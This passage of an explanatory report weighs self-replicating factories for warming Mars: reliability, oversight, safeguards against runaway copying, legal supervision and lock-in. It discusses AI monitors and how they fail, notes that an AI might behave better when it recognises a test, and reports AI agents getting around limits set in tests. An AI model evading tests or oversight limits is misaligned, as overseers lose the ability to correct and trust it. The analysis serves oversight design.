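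Reliability matters even more as the number of machines grows. The roadmap's units might need about 550 repairs a day. If robots handled 99 per cent of them, people would have to deal with five or six, which seems manageable. If each of Freitas's 18 billion factories failed once a year, there would be about 49 million breakdowns a day. Robots would have to fix all but one in a million to leave people with about 50.

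Information closure, like matter closure, therefore has to rise with the number of factories. Ellery accepts that people could supervise some work remotely, but says that frequent human intervention would be impractical with a rapidly growing number of machines.

### Whether failure is really unlikely

Kite and colleagues nevertheless rate robotic manufacturing as unlikely to fail. They rate the consequences of failure as high because the factories they propose must run with little human help. They don't clearly explain why failure is unlikely, and they expect Martian soil to cause new problems even after practice on the Moon.

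The rating is easier to defend if it covers only the pilot factory, which wouldn't have to make its own robots or chips and would probably have a crew nearby to fix jams.

The rating for autonomy alone gives too favourable an impression of the factory's chances, because Kite and colleagues count some related problems as separate risks. They rate trouble in scaling up particle production as highly likely, because going from a laboratory to full production usually takes more than a decade on Earth and would take longer for Mars. They rate as medium the likelihood that deployment will be harder or more expensive than expected, for example because equipment fails often.

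A low likelihood of failure is a reasonable rating for a pilot factory with a crew nearby, though this is untested. A medium rating would be fairer for 200,000 units that have to run for decades. A self-replicating seed sent before people arrive would almost certainly fail with present technology, because no one has built a machine that can make all of its own parts, even in a laboratory with engineers present.

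### A test that could settle it

Freitas and Gilbreath recommended that NASA start with a small replicating system in a laboratory, run it by remote control at first, and automate it in stages. That approach, like the staged plan in *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, would show which parts limited closure before anyone paid to send a complete factory.

A convincing final test would use a full seed factory in a chamber with Martian air, temperatures and imitation soil. The factory would get no more power than solar panels it had made could supply on Mars. It would have to build a complete copy of itself, and engineers would record the weight of everything they brought in and every hour they spent helping. The test should include at least 26 months without deliveries because that is the usual wait between launches to Mars.

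Testing a single copy would not be enough, because small defects could build up over generations. Freitas's plan needs 34 doublings. If each new generation worked 1 per cent less well than the one before, the last would work 71 per cent as well as the original. With a loss of 5 per cent each time, it would work 17 per cent as well. The test should therefore continue for enough generations to show whether performance levels off or keeps falling.

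Success in a chamber would not show that the machines could handle uneven ground, so the next trial should take place in a desert, where they would have to find and dig their own ore among boulders and loose sand. A final trial on Mars would have to show that they could do the same in cold and dust.

A factory that could not make all of its own parts could still be useful. If it reached 97 per cent closure and its imported parts lasted ten years, it could support an industry large enough to maintain an engineered aerosol, but it would be useless for Freitas's plan to cover Mars.

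## Whether people could oversee the machines

Even if a factory on Mars could copy itself, people would still have to oversee it. They would need to see what the machines were doing, judge whether it was right, stop them if it wasn't, and correct the fault. Distance would make all of this harder, but the number of machines would be the bigger problem.

### What distance does to oversight

A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. When the delay is longest, an operator on Earth who sees a digger rolling toward a cliff is watching something that happened 22 minutes ago, and an order to stop will take another 22 minutes to arrive. Only the machine or somebody on Mars could react in time to prevent the accident.

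If a factory takes a year to build another, people on Earth have time to examine the half-built copy, argue about it and send an order. About every 26 months, the Sun comes between the two planets and disrupts radio contact, and NASA usually stops sending commands to its Mars spacecraft for about two weeks. Even if the number of factories doubled every year, it would grow by less than 3 per cent in those two weeks. A relay satellite well to one side of the Sun could keep a link open.

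Machines are harder to monitor when there are many of them. A link to Earth carrying 100 megabits per second would be far faster than today's links from Mars. If the 18 billion factories in Freitas's plan to cover the planet shared it equally, each could send one bit every three minutes. Computers on Mars would have to summarise the reports, and people would see only the summaries.

To judge the machines, people must know what the machines should be doing. Freitas's plan would take about 350 years, or roughly a dozen generations of staff. Later supervisors would be responsible for a design that nobody alive had drawn or tested. Each generation would also have to pass on the codes for commanding the machines, without losing them or letting anyone steal them.

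An order to stop is easy to send, but every machine has to receive it and carry it out, because a single machine that kept copying itself could start the growth again. Software faults are also fairly easy to correct, since operators can send a new program by radio, but a badly cut gear has to be repaired on site.

### How many supervisors it would take

Suppose one person could supervise 1,000 factories. The ratio is invented, and it is generous to the plan, since an eight-hour day would leave about 29 seconds for each factory. Freitas's plan would need

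1.8 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 1,000 = 18 million supervisors.

That is the number on duty at any moment. Filling those posts around the clock would take about 76 million people working 40 hours a week. Half of them would have to start in the last year of growth, when the number of factories doubled.

Smaller projects need far fewer people. The table also shows how often someone would have to give approval if every new machine required it.

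| Plan | Machines | Supervisors on duty | New machines to approve at the busiest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-particle units shipped from Earth | 200,000 | 200 | 16 a day |
| Self-copying factories that maintain an engineered aerosol | 50,000 | 50 | About 70 a day |
| Self-copying factories that cover Mars | 18 billion | 18 million | Nearly 300 a second |

People could therefore supervise either plan to warm Mars, including the one in which factories copy themselves. If factories covered the planet, each person on a staff of 5,000 would be responsible for 3.6 million of them, so the staff would have to leave most of the monitoring to software and oversee that software instead.

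### Faulty copies

Suppose one copy in a billion has a fault that passes inspection, and that its own copies inherit the fault. Building 18 billion factories would then start about

1.8 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁹ = 18

faulty lines. About nine of these would start in the last year and have no descendants by the time growth stopped. A fault that arose ten years earlier would have spread to about 1,000 factories, but there is only about a 2 per cent chance that any fault would arise that early. With 50,000 factories and the same error rate, the chance of even one faulty line is about 1 in 20,000.

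Most faults would only make a factory work badly, but a fault that made it ignore the order to stop copying itself would be dangerous. Such a fault is also more likely to survive, because a factory that can't receive a stop order can still build copies, unlike one with a broken furnace. Engineers could avoid this by making copying depend on a working safety system.

#### The argument over runaway machines

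Scientists have argued about runaway self-replicating machines since the early 1980s, in a debate about aliens. The physicist Frank Tipler claimed that any advanced civilisation would explore the galaxy with self-replicating probes, so the absence of probes here means no such civilisation exists. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build them. A mutated probe might destroy its makers, or escape the limits on its reproduction and turn the galaxy into copies of itself. Sagan and Newman assumed that nobody could safely rely on catching every error. Tipler accepted that mutations were a danger, but thought engineers could design the probes so that a faulty copy could not reproduce.

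Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, takes Tipler's side. He suggests a checksum might be enough. A checksum is a number calculated from a program, and it almost always changes if the program does, so a machine could check it before starting work. Wiley points out that computers refresh every bit of their working memory thousands of times a second, with very few undetected errors.

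Wiley also compares runaway probes to cancer. Probes would have to copy themselves about 100 billion times to explore the galaxy. A human body's cells divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime, yet many people never develop a malignant tumour. Wiley assumes that engineers would control copying at least as well as evolution has, and concludes that the risk of runaway probes across the whole galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's lifetime risk of cancer.

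*Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) rejects that comparison because each probe would have many parts that correspond to cells, as well as complex software. The same objection applies on Mars. If each of 18 billion factories had about 560,000 parts, the number of parts made would equal the number of cell divisions in a body. Cancer is also too common to be a reassuring standard. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, attributes around 30 per cent of deaths in developed countries to it.

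*Slingshot Dynamics* agrees with Wiley that fear of mutations would not stop every civilisation from building probes. That may be true, and one reckless civilisation would be enough to fill the galaxy with them. But this doesn't much help people deciding about Mars, who need to know whether the machines would be safe.

#### Copies that get worse

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, predicts the opposite failure, in which the machines get worse until they can no longer copy themselves. Even if the software has no errors, an imprecise machine can make imprecise parts, and the next machine, built from those parts, is less precise still.

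Kowald takes the idea from biology. Cells make proteins with structures called ribosomes, which also contain proteins, so a faulty ribosome can help make more faulty ribosomes. In mathematical models, if accuracy is below a critical level, the errors build up until the cell fails. Above that level, where living cells normally stay, the error rate stabilizes.

He illustrates the decline with a simple model. If each generation works a fraction q as well as the one before, then after n generations the machines work at a level of

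S(n) = qⁿ,

and the time to make a copy is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d).

Here k sets the copying speed at the start, and S_d is the level at which copying stops. Kowald chooses a loss of 5 per cent per generation and sets S_d at 10 per cent, which the machines reach after 45 generations. Freitas's plan needs 34 doublings, so it would finish before copying stopped. But if the first copies took a year each, a copy in the 34th generation would take about 11 years.

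Kowald accepts that designers could avoid this decline, but assumes they would choose not to, because extra inspections need more time and equipment, and people care little about a probe that will arrive thousands of years after they die. This argument is weaker for Mars, because half of the factories would come from the last doubling, and their quality would matter a great deal to whoever wanted the oxygen. The factories could also check their parts against the wavelength of laser light, which doesn't wear out as a gauge does.

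In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) answers both Kowald and Sagan by pointing to error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to a program so that a machine can find and repair mistakes in it. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) repeats the argument and says that the number of probes keeps growing as long as they copy themselves faster than they fail.

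Error-correcting codes are a good defence against software errors, though they would have to be very strong. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben aim for one wrong bit in 10¹⁵, a target meant for about a million machines. At that rate, copying a seed factory's 272-billion-bit description of itself 18 billion times would produce about 5 million wrong bits. Stronger codes could remove nearly all of them with a modest amount of extra memory. But no code can repair a badly cut gear, so Ellery's reply doesn't address the hardware errors that Kowald describes. To catch those, the factory would have to measure its parts and reject the bad ones.

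### Safeguards against unwanted copying

Engineers have proposed several ways to limit copying. The most useful would require each factory to get permission before copying itself, so that growth would stop if the safety system broke.

#### Instructions from outside

A factory could receive its building instructions by radio instead of storing them, so it would stop copying itself if the broadcast stopped. Ralph Merkle proposed a similar arrangement for microscopic machines. One broadcast can serve any number of factories. At 100 megabits per second, sending the 272 billion bits of instructions would take about 45 minutes.

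The weakness of broadcasting instructions is that a factory with enough memory could record them and carry on without permission. A mistake in the broadcast would also reach every factory at once, as would a false broadcast from someone who had stolen the codes. Ellery sees an advantage in broadcasting because engineers could upgrade old machines remotely, but an attacker could use the same channel.

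Ellery and Eiben would also stop the machines from sending messages to one another, so that they couldn't pool their computing power. But factories that share roads and supplies need to coordinate. Ellery and Eiben would fix the machines' control settings before launch to prevent them from learning new behaviour, though they acknowledge that the settings may need adjusting because no two circuits come out exactly alike.

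#### Limits on the number of copies

In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery proposes limiting how many times a machine can copy itself, with a mechanism modeled on human cells. In most of these cells, the ends of the chromosomes, called telomeres, get shorter with each division, and after about 50 divisions the cell stops dividing. Ellery's machine would store its program in magnetic memory with a tail of blank memory cells. Before making a copy, it would physically remove one cell from its own tail, then give the copy a tail of the same reduced length. When no cells were left in the tail, the machine could make no more copies.

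If each machine makes one copy at a time, a tail of n cells allows at most 2ⁿ machines. Sixteen cells would allow about 65,000, enough to maintain an engineered aerosol. The limit is sensitive to mistakes in the tail's length, because ten extra cells would raise it to 67 million.

Ellery would prefer each machine to make two copies per generation, which would produce more than 1.5 million machines in 13 generations. But this would require a second counter, and if that counter jammed, the machine could go on copying itself without shortening its tail. He compares this to cancer, in which cells often switch on an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres. As a backup, he would give each machine a computer virus that would disable its control circuits if it began a third copy. The virus would be stored in the same memory as the program, so an error there could damage the virus too.

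Wear is another problem for a project that lasts centuries. Freitas and Merkle expect a replicating machine to wear out or suffer damage after a finite number of copies. If each factory lasted ten years, 330 years of oxygen production would require more than 30 rounds of replacements, but a factory with no tail left could not build a replacement. People would need a way to lengthen the tails, and anyone who stole that method could remove the limit on copying.

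#### Parts that the factory can't make

Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that the ability to self-replicate is a poor measure of whether a machine could run out of control or fall into the wrong hands. What the machine needs from outside also matters. A factory that can't make all its own parts has to import the rest, so people could limit its growth by refusing to send them.

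Ellery and Eiben designed two such controls for the Moon. Their machines would need salt from Earth, for its sodium and chlorine, and tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from a central mine near the lunar south pole. Without the salt, the machines could not make some of their magnets, glass and plastics. Ellery and Eiben say the salt control would not work on Mars, where chlorine is common in the soil. Computer chips would be a better control there because they are so hard to make.

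People could reconsider at each launch window if they shipped only enough chips for a set number of new factories, since growth would stop when the chips ran out. For this control to work, the chips would have to be scarce on Mars as well as essential. At 35 grams per factory, one Starship carrying 100 tonnes could supply nearly 3 million factories, so a single stolen cargo could defeat the control. Machines that already had their chips would also keep running even if shipments stopped.

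A stricter option is to let only one central plant build factories. Ellery and Eiben reject this as impractical because it gives up most of the benefit of self-replication. But for 50,000 factories, building them all at a few closely watched plants might be worth the slower growth.

They also warn that partial control over how machines learn and evolve is worse than none, because it creates an "illusion of control". That seems too strong as a general rule. A limit that prevents nine out of ten runaways is still worth having, as long as people don't relax their other precautions because of it.

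#### An AI monitor on every factory

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting a superintelligent AI monitor on every probe that leaves the solar system. The monitor would be powerful enough to overrule everyone in the colony the probe founds. It would watch large industrial sites, prevent a short list of catastrophic acts, and stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of the monitor aboard. Forethought thinks this may be necessary because help or punishment from another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive.

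Monitors on Mars would not need that much power, because people on Earth are only minutes away by radio. A monitor could freeze a suspicious factory and wait for their answer. False alarms would still be a problem. If each factory's monitor raised one false alarm every million days, people would receive 18,000 a day from 18 billion factories, but only one every 20 days from 50,000.

The proposal's other weaknesses apply here too. If all the monitors were identical, one bug could disable or misdirect all of them. Using several designs would reduce that risk, but Forethought points out that each extra design increases the chance that at least one is flawed. People would also need a way to correct mistakes in the rules that an intruder couldn't use to rewrite them. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the monitors would enforce only their narrow rules, and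 nobody can yet give such guarantees.

Somebody would therefore have to check the monitors. Inspecting a random sample works well for common faults. If one monitor in 1,000 were faulty, inspecting about 3,000 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. For the same chance of finding a faulty line of 1,000 among 18 billion, people would need about 54 million inspections. They could also plant harmless faults and count how many the monitors reported, although a capable AI system might behave better when it recognised a test.

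Shipping the monitors from Earth would also be safer than letting the factories make them, because a faulty factory might build a faulty monitor. If a factory couldn't run without a monitor, the monitor could also serve as the part that people withhold.

### How much freedom to give the machines

*Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence* (Richards, Cernev and colleagues, 2023) describes four levels of human involvement: in command (high intervention), in the loop (medium), on the loop (low) and out of the loop (none). Richards and colleagues would give a system more freedom as it proved reliable, and bring people back in when it faced a new kind of decision or a moral dilemma. Where a mistake could kill someone, they want people to stay at least in the loop permanently.

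On Mars, how much human oversight the machines need depends partly on how fast a decision has to be made. A digger near a cliff has to act by itself, while a factory that takes a year to build a copy of itself can wait for approval. Moral decisions can often wait too. Richards and colleagues give the example of robots that wipe out native life while terraforming a planet, and suggest that a machine should ask for guidance if it encounters extraterrestrial life. A factory that found possible microbes could stop digging until people replied, but it would first have to recognise them, which might be difficult for a machine designed to process rock.

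Richards and colleagues also want records of each system's decisions, regular independent audits, and a reliable way to shut everything down after a serious security breach. But they caution that human oversight is no "silver bullet", because people may be unable to intervene effectively as AI systems become more complex. They don't test whether any of their recommendations would work.

The National Academies' appendix on AI is mostly about what machines could do. It suggests that AI agents could act as a virtual support team for astronauts, managing complex tasks, predicting when equipment will need maintenance and keeping track of supplies. According to the appendix, chips that can withstand radiation should also become feasible with enough investment, so large language models could run on Mars without waiting for signals from Earth. That would solve much of the delay problem, but the appendix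 does not cover who would supervise robots that kept working after a crew went home.

AI agents have already got around limits that people set for them in tests on Earth. Those were software agents, which could act in seconds and try again if they failed. A factory controller with fixed settings would have far fewer options, and a factory that takes a year to copy itself gives people more time to react. The tests are therefore little evidence of how likely a factory is to run out of control. But they are a reason not to rely on any single limit, especially since a factory that has to cope with unfamiliar ground may need a more general AI system than Ellery and Eiben have in mind.

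### The legal duty to supervise

Governments already have a legal duty to oversee private projects in space. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each country internationally responsible for its national activities there, including those of private companies. It requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities by the appropriate country. A government that licensed a company to launch a seed factory to Mars would therefore be legally required to keep supervising the project after launch.

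The treaty doesn't define "continuing supervision" or say how closely a government has to watch. GCSP's *OuterSpace and AI* (2026) points out that countries wrote it long before autonomous AI existed, and asks whether the launching country, the software developer or the private operator would be responsible if an AI-controlled spacecraft caused a collision. Under Article VI, the country remains responsible to other countries whatever the company or its software did, but the article doesn't settle how the country would recover its costs from the company, which might no longer exist.

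Article VIII lets a country keep jurisdiction over an object that it launched and registered, but a factory's copies, built on Mars from Martian rock, would never have been launched. The duty in Article VI would probably still cover them, because it applies to activities. But under the 1972 Liability Convention, a country pays for damage to another country's space object away from Earth's surface only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. Fault could be difficult to prove if the machine that caused the damage was 30 generations removed from the one that the government had approved.

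A government could meet its duty more easily by putting limits in the licence. It could authorise a fixed number of factories, require new approval before each doubling, and make the operator show regularly that the machines still obeyed an order to stop. An operator with 50,000 factories could plausibly comply. If there were 18 billion, the government would have to rely on AI monitors that it had no good way to check, which probably would not count as supervision.

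## Which decisions would be hard to undo

A licence that limits how many factories an operator builds can't repair damage that the machines have already done. Some mistakes on Mars would be easy to reverse, but others would lead to lock-in, where people can no longer change an early choice, or could do so only by making sacrifices that few would accept.

Decisions about terraforming could become hard to undo in four ways. Mars could change physically and irreversibly, for example if microbes from Earth spread through its soil. People could come to depend on the project so heavily that stopping it would put their lives at risk. Whoever acted first could gain control over what everyone else can do there. Or the machines could keep working toward a goal after people had changed their minds about it.

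Any of these can happen without the others. A haze of engineered aerosol would mostly fall out of the air within a few years if the factories stopped, but a town that relied on its warmth would have to keep them running.

### Reversing each step

Researchers have modelled the reversal of aerosol warming, but most of the other times in this table are rough estimates.

| Step | How people could reverse it | How long it would take | What would remain |
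|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse membranes | Remove the sheets | Days at the surface, most of a year a metre down | A site with less ice, because some escaped as vapour |
| Orbiting reflectors | Turn the mirrors away | Days for the surface to cool | Mirrors in orbit, and perhaps the carbon dioxide they had vaporised |
| Engineered aerosols | Stop making particles | About three years if each particle lasts one year | Fallen particles, and changes to the water cycle that last decades or more |
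| Microbes released outdoors | No known method, though refreezing Mars would make many dormant | Possibly never | Living or dormant cells |
| Self-replicating machines | Order them to stop, then dismantle them | Minutes to send the order, decades to clear the machines | Pits, scrap metal and any machine that ignored the order |
| Oxygen atmosphere | Burn the buried organic matter, or let rock absorb the oxygen | Probably centuries or longer | Altered air, soil and rock |

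The aerosol figure comes from a short calculation. If particles last τ years on average, the share of the haze left t years after production stops is

e^(−t/τ).

If the particles last a year on average and the warming shrinks in proportion to the haze, Mars would go from 35 K warmer than today to 13 K warmer after one year, 5 K after two and 2 K after three. The decline might be slower, because Kite and colleagues estimate that a thirtieth of the aluminium would still give more than a tenth of the warming.

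Water would take longer to return to its old pattern. *Modelling the long-term impacts of artificial warming on the Martian water cycle* describes simulations in which a factory released particles for five Martian years, followed by 15 Martian years (about 28 Earth years) without releases. For every 20 K of warming, the air held ten times as much water vapour. Ice moved from the edge of the north polar cap to the south polar cap. These changes lasted at least decades after the release ended, but the simulations were too short to show when the planet would have recovered.

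Ice is slow to move back because it reflects sunlight and cools as it turns to vapour. If it settled on high ground, the thin air there would make it even harder to melt. The model used a fixed pattern of dust and left out the buried carbon dioxide ice, so its results are better evidence that recovery would be slow than of how long it would take.

Some ways of making warming cheaper would also make it harder to reverse. A haze of longer-lasting particles would cost less to maintain, but if the particles lasted ten years on average, the haze would take about 30 years to fall to 5 per cent of its original amount. Kite and colleagues want to know whether Mars has a threshold beyond which warming would sustain itself, although their main plans assume that it doesn't. Crossing such a threshold would save a great deal of money but remove the "off" switch that Kite and Wordsworth want any global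 experiment to have.

The time needed to dismantle self-replicating machines depends on how many there are. If a factory takes as long to dismantle as to build, and half the remaining factories dismantle the other half each year, getting from 50,000 factories down to one would take about 16 years, roughly as long as building them took. This assumes that every machine responds to commands. The dismantling would also leave 5 million tonnes of scrap on the surface.

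### When people depend on the warmth

A short particle lifetime makes a test easy to reverse, but it would make a stoppage dangerous once people relied on the warmth. They could still choose to stop the warming, but doing so could ruin crops and freeze the water supply. Kite and colleagues accept that when lives depend on the technology, "reversibility becomes undesirable". They rate the risk as medium in both likelihood and consequence.

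The next table shows what would happen if every factory stopped at once, again assuming that the warming shrinks in proportion to the haze. The 26 months is the usual wait between launches from Earth to Mars, and the journey would add several more months.

| Effective particle lifetime | Time to lose the first 5 K of 35 K | Warming left after 26 months | Time for 95 per cent of the haze to clear |
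|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 4 weeks | Less than 1 K | 18 months |
| 1 year | 8 weeks | 4 K | 3 years |
| 5 years | 9 months | 23 K | 15 years |
| 10 years | 18 months | 28 K | 30 years |
| 14 years | 26 months | 30 K | 42 years |

If the particles lasted one year, most of the warmth could be gone before replacement parts arrived. Particles that lasted 14 years would solve that problem, but anyone who wanted to end the experiment would have to wait four decades for the haze to clear.

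A reserve of particles would be a better solution. Keeping up the haze for 26 months would take about 11 million tonnes of aluminium particles if each lasted a year. As solid metal, that would fill a cube 160 metres across. Building up the reserve would take more than two years of full production, and the equipment for releasing it would need its own power supply. But the reserve could keep Mars warm through a breakdown, and because the particles could still be short-lived, people could let the planet cool if they chose.

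Spreading production over many sites would protect people from a local breakdown but not from a decision on Earth to stop paying. Kite and colleagues warn that society might give up on sending people to space if a crew died and exploration offered no quick financial return. Evacuation would then be difficult, because moving 10,000 people at 100 per ship would take 100 ships able to return to Earth, and the roadmap's cost estimates assume that ships sent to Mars never come back.

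Kite and colleagues recommend waiting to release microbes until society has committed to a large population on Mars. This would keep people at a small base from making a hasty decision for the whole planet, but it would also delay the irreversible steps until more people could be hurt if something went wrong.

It would be safer to require that the settlers be able to survive without the artificial climate. They would need sealed habitats with their own heat, water and food, and enough supplies to last until help arrived. They would have less reason to want a warmer planet, but they could still choose to stop warming it.

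### Control by whoever acts first

Dependence on the factories would also give power to whoever ran them, because they could threaten to let the planet cool. The Outer Space Treaty prevents a country from turning that power into legal ownership of Mars. Article II, reproduced in UNOOSA's *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, rules out national appropriation by a claim of sovereignty or "by means of use or occupation", so a country whose robots had worked in the Hellas basin for a century would have no right to annex it.

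Unlike land, equipment on Mars can be owned. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, being on another world does not affect who owns an object, even one built there, though it is unclear whether this covers machines made entirely from Martian rock. An operator could therefore fill a valley with its machines without owning the valley. Article I guarantees free access to all areas, and Article XII opens installations to visitors from other countries on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. Neither provision would help much if machines already occupied the only good site, and good sites may be scarce. Kite and colleagues note that three of SpaceX's seven leading candidate landing sites are next to debris-covered glaciers, a valuable source of water.

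According to *Space governance*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws on private rights to space resources. These laws fill gaps in the international rules, but they let the first companies to extract resources start with their own governments' backing.

A country could control the Martian climate without claiming any land. Wind would spread an engineered aerosol everywhere, so the first operator to build enough factories would choose the temperature for the whole planet. Others could add more aerosol to warm Mars further but could not easily remove it to cool the planet, so whoever wanted the most warming would have an advantage.

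#### The duty to consult

Article IX gives other countries a chance to object. A government must consult internationally before starting any activity that it has reason to believe could harmfully interfere with other countries' peaceful use of space. Another country that expects interference can also request consultation. Releasing enough particles to warm the planet would probably require consultation, because the particles would reduce the output of other countries' solar panels and could interfere with their equipment.

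The duty is weak, though. The government planning the project is the first to judge whether it would cause interference, and the article doesn't require the talks to end in agreement. The article also protects other countries' activities, so it might not apply to a part of Mars that nobody was using. A single seed factory would interfere with almost nobody when it landed, but the factories descended from it could eventually affect everyone's activities. So consultations would have to take place before launch and consider everything the seed could become.

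A government could also leave the treaty by giving one year's notice under Article XVI. Self-copying factories would double in number in that time. Because the usual wait for a launch to Mars is longer than a year, other countries might be unable to send anything in response before the withdrawal took effect.

#### Why early choices might last

Longtermists, who give great weight to the effects of present choices on the distant future, see early activity in space as a chance to set lasting rules. 80,000 Hours warns that a race to land the first people on Mars "could cement uncooperative norms". It also describes self-replicating probes that could spread through much of the universe so quickly that people could no longer reverse decisions about who controlled them. Its hopeful precedent is the US Constitution, which survived while the country's population grew more than a hundredfold.

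80,000 Hours calls this case very speculative. Mars is a weaker example than another star system because people on Earth could talk to settlers within minutes, trade with them and refuse them supplies. Early control might still last if one operator had the best ice, the only particle factories and machines that could multiply before a rival arrived. The danger depends more on whether others can still set up there than on who lands first.

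Early rules can also fail. The 1979 Moon Agreement set demanding rules on resources, but the leading space powers did not join. 80,000 Hours suggests that governments might compromise more easily over the distant future because they care less about such late gains, though it concedes that experience may not support this. If so, governments might agree more easily on whether Mars should ever have breathable air than on who can mine a particular glacier, and they could settle the first question without waiting for the second.

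### Goals fixed in the machines

People might lose control even if no country or company seized it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that advanced AI could keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They think such stability would be possible but don't claim that anyone is likely to create it.

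They argue first that computers can correct small errors in stored data and keep copies in many places, so only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate act could erase a goal. Computers could also store an AI system that understood the goal well enough to apply it to new cases. A terraforming system could easily preserve its goal this way, because the desired temperature and pressure would fit in a few lines and thousands of factories could keep copies. The same error-correcting codes that stop faults from spreading could therefore also preserve a bad goal.

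The AI systems would also have to pursue the goal faithfully, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Finnveden and colleagues think this version of the problem is probably solvable, because the systems would need only human-level ability and a dominant institution could keep less careful rivals from competing. A factory controller might need even less ability. But "make Mars habitable" is vague, since lichens need far less than people do. A controller designed to make breathable air might keep working toward it after people had decided that a planet of lichens was enough.

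The systems must then keep the same goal as they learn. An institution could reset them often, have less experienced copies check their work, or ask a fresh copy of the original to judge difficult cases. It could also forbid them to think about ideas that might change their values. Some of these restrictions would suit Mars, since a machine that digs has little need to consider such ideas. But the machines would need years of experience with local ground, and a reset could erase it. They might also have to decide whether a strange chemical pattern counted as life, which could change what their instructions meant in practice.

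The last condition is that nobody else can stop the institution. Finnveden and colleagues imagine one with uncontested economic and military power, set up by most of the world's major powers. A small terraforming system would not meet this condition. The operators of 50,000 aerosol factories could not resist governments that withheld chips, took over the controls or sent machines to dismantle the factories. The operators of Freitas's 18 billion factories might be able to resist, because the factories would produce so much.

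The argument that goals could last for millions of years therefore applies, at most, to a plan that covers Mars with self-copying factories. Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storing goals and defending an institution than about keeping those goals from drifting. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this century unusually important, but he calls his own account of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*.

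Goal lock-in seems more likely to happen for an ordinary reason. If a town depended on the haze, operators might be afraid to change or restart the software that maintained it, so an old goal could remain in place. Engineers could reduce this risk by using several independent controllers and replacing one at a time while the others kept the factories running.

#### When goals drift

A project can also fail because people or machines abandon its goal too easily. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years. Making the oxygen for Mars would take much longer: about 350 years in Freitas's plan, or 5,400 years if it came from photosynthesis at the rate of Arctic tundra.

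Suppose an institution has a fixed chance p of giving up its goal each year. Its chance of still pursuing the goal after n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 per cent, an institution has only a 3 per cent chance of lasting for Freitas's 350 years. For an even chance of lasting 5,400 years, p could be no more than about 1 in 7,800. No government has shown that kind of stability, so a very long project would need either unusually durable institutions or stages worth completing on their own.

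Machines could reduce random drift by voting. If each of five controllers had an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading an instruction, the chance that at least three would misread it would be about 1 in 100,000. But voting would not help if all five shared a design flaw or had learned from the same misleading data.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except those that people want, such as democratic votes. For Mars, this might mean that the machines must always obey a valid order to stop growing, while people could still change the target temperature. The hard part is deciding whose votes would count when settlers and people on Earth disagreed. A fixed rule that gave one side all the power would itself be a form of lock-in.

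### Keeping the choice open

Supporters of early action reply that waiting also removes options. 80,000 Hours argues that a serious delay may need more international agreement than governments can achieve, because companies want profits and countries worry about their rivals. Kite and colleagues add that research should start now because scaling up particle production would take a long time.

These are good reasons to continue research and negotiate early, but they don't justify rushing to change the planet. Left alone, Mars won't warm for billions of years, so later generations can still decide to warm it. Once life has been established there, they may be unable to restore the old planet or recover the scientific record. Waiting mostly risks losing political choices, such as who writes the rules.

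The possibility that someone else will act first is more serious. It could justify building equipment to monitor Mars, or agreeing on limits before anyone has a working seed factory. 80,000 Hours says that arms control may be easier before anyone has built or tested a weapon, and the same reasoning may apply here, since governments would be giving up a machine that nobody owns yet. But sending a seed factory to prevent a rival from sending one would create the lock-in that both sides feared.

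Staged approval is the most practical compromise. The roadmap already has reversible test stages, but the criteria for passing them are mainly technical. Governments could also require the operator to switch the system off and show that nearby people could manage without it. They would have to be willing to refuse approval, which would get harder after the project had spent several billion dollars.

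Approval could also expire unless governments renewed it. This would work fairly well for machines shipped from Earth. The roadmap's fleet of carbon-particle units would grow by about 5,700 a year, and an operator whose approval had lapsed could not launch more. Once people depended on the warmth, though, only permission for expansion should expire. If permission for maintenance could expire too, a political deadlock could cut off their heat.

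Expiry dates on approvals are much less useful once machines copy themselves. If the number of factories doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold during a five-year approval. A licence that limited the number of factories would be safer than one that limited the number of years, but it would work only if the machines could not build more without new permission or an essential imported part.

Consultation under Article IX would still be useful before the first seed factory left Earth, but later talks could stop the growth only if the machines still responded to commands. Governments could require an operator to shut down and dismantle a dozen factories on Mars, including copies that other copies had built, and should refuse a request for 50,000 if the operator fails.
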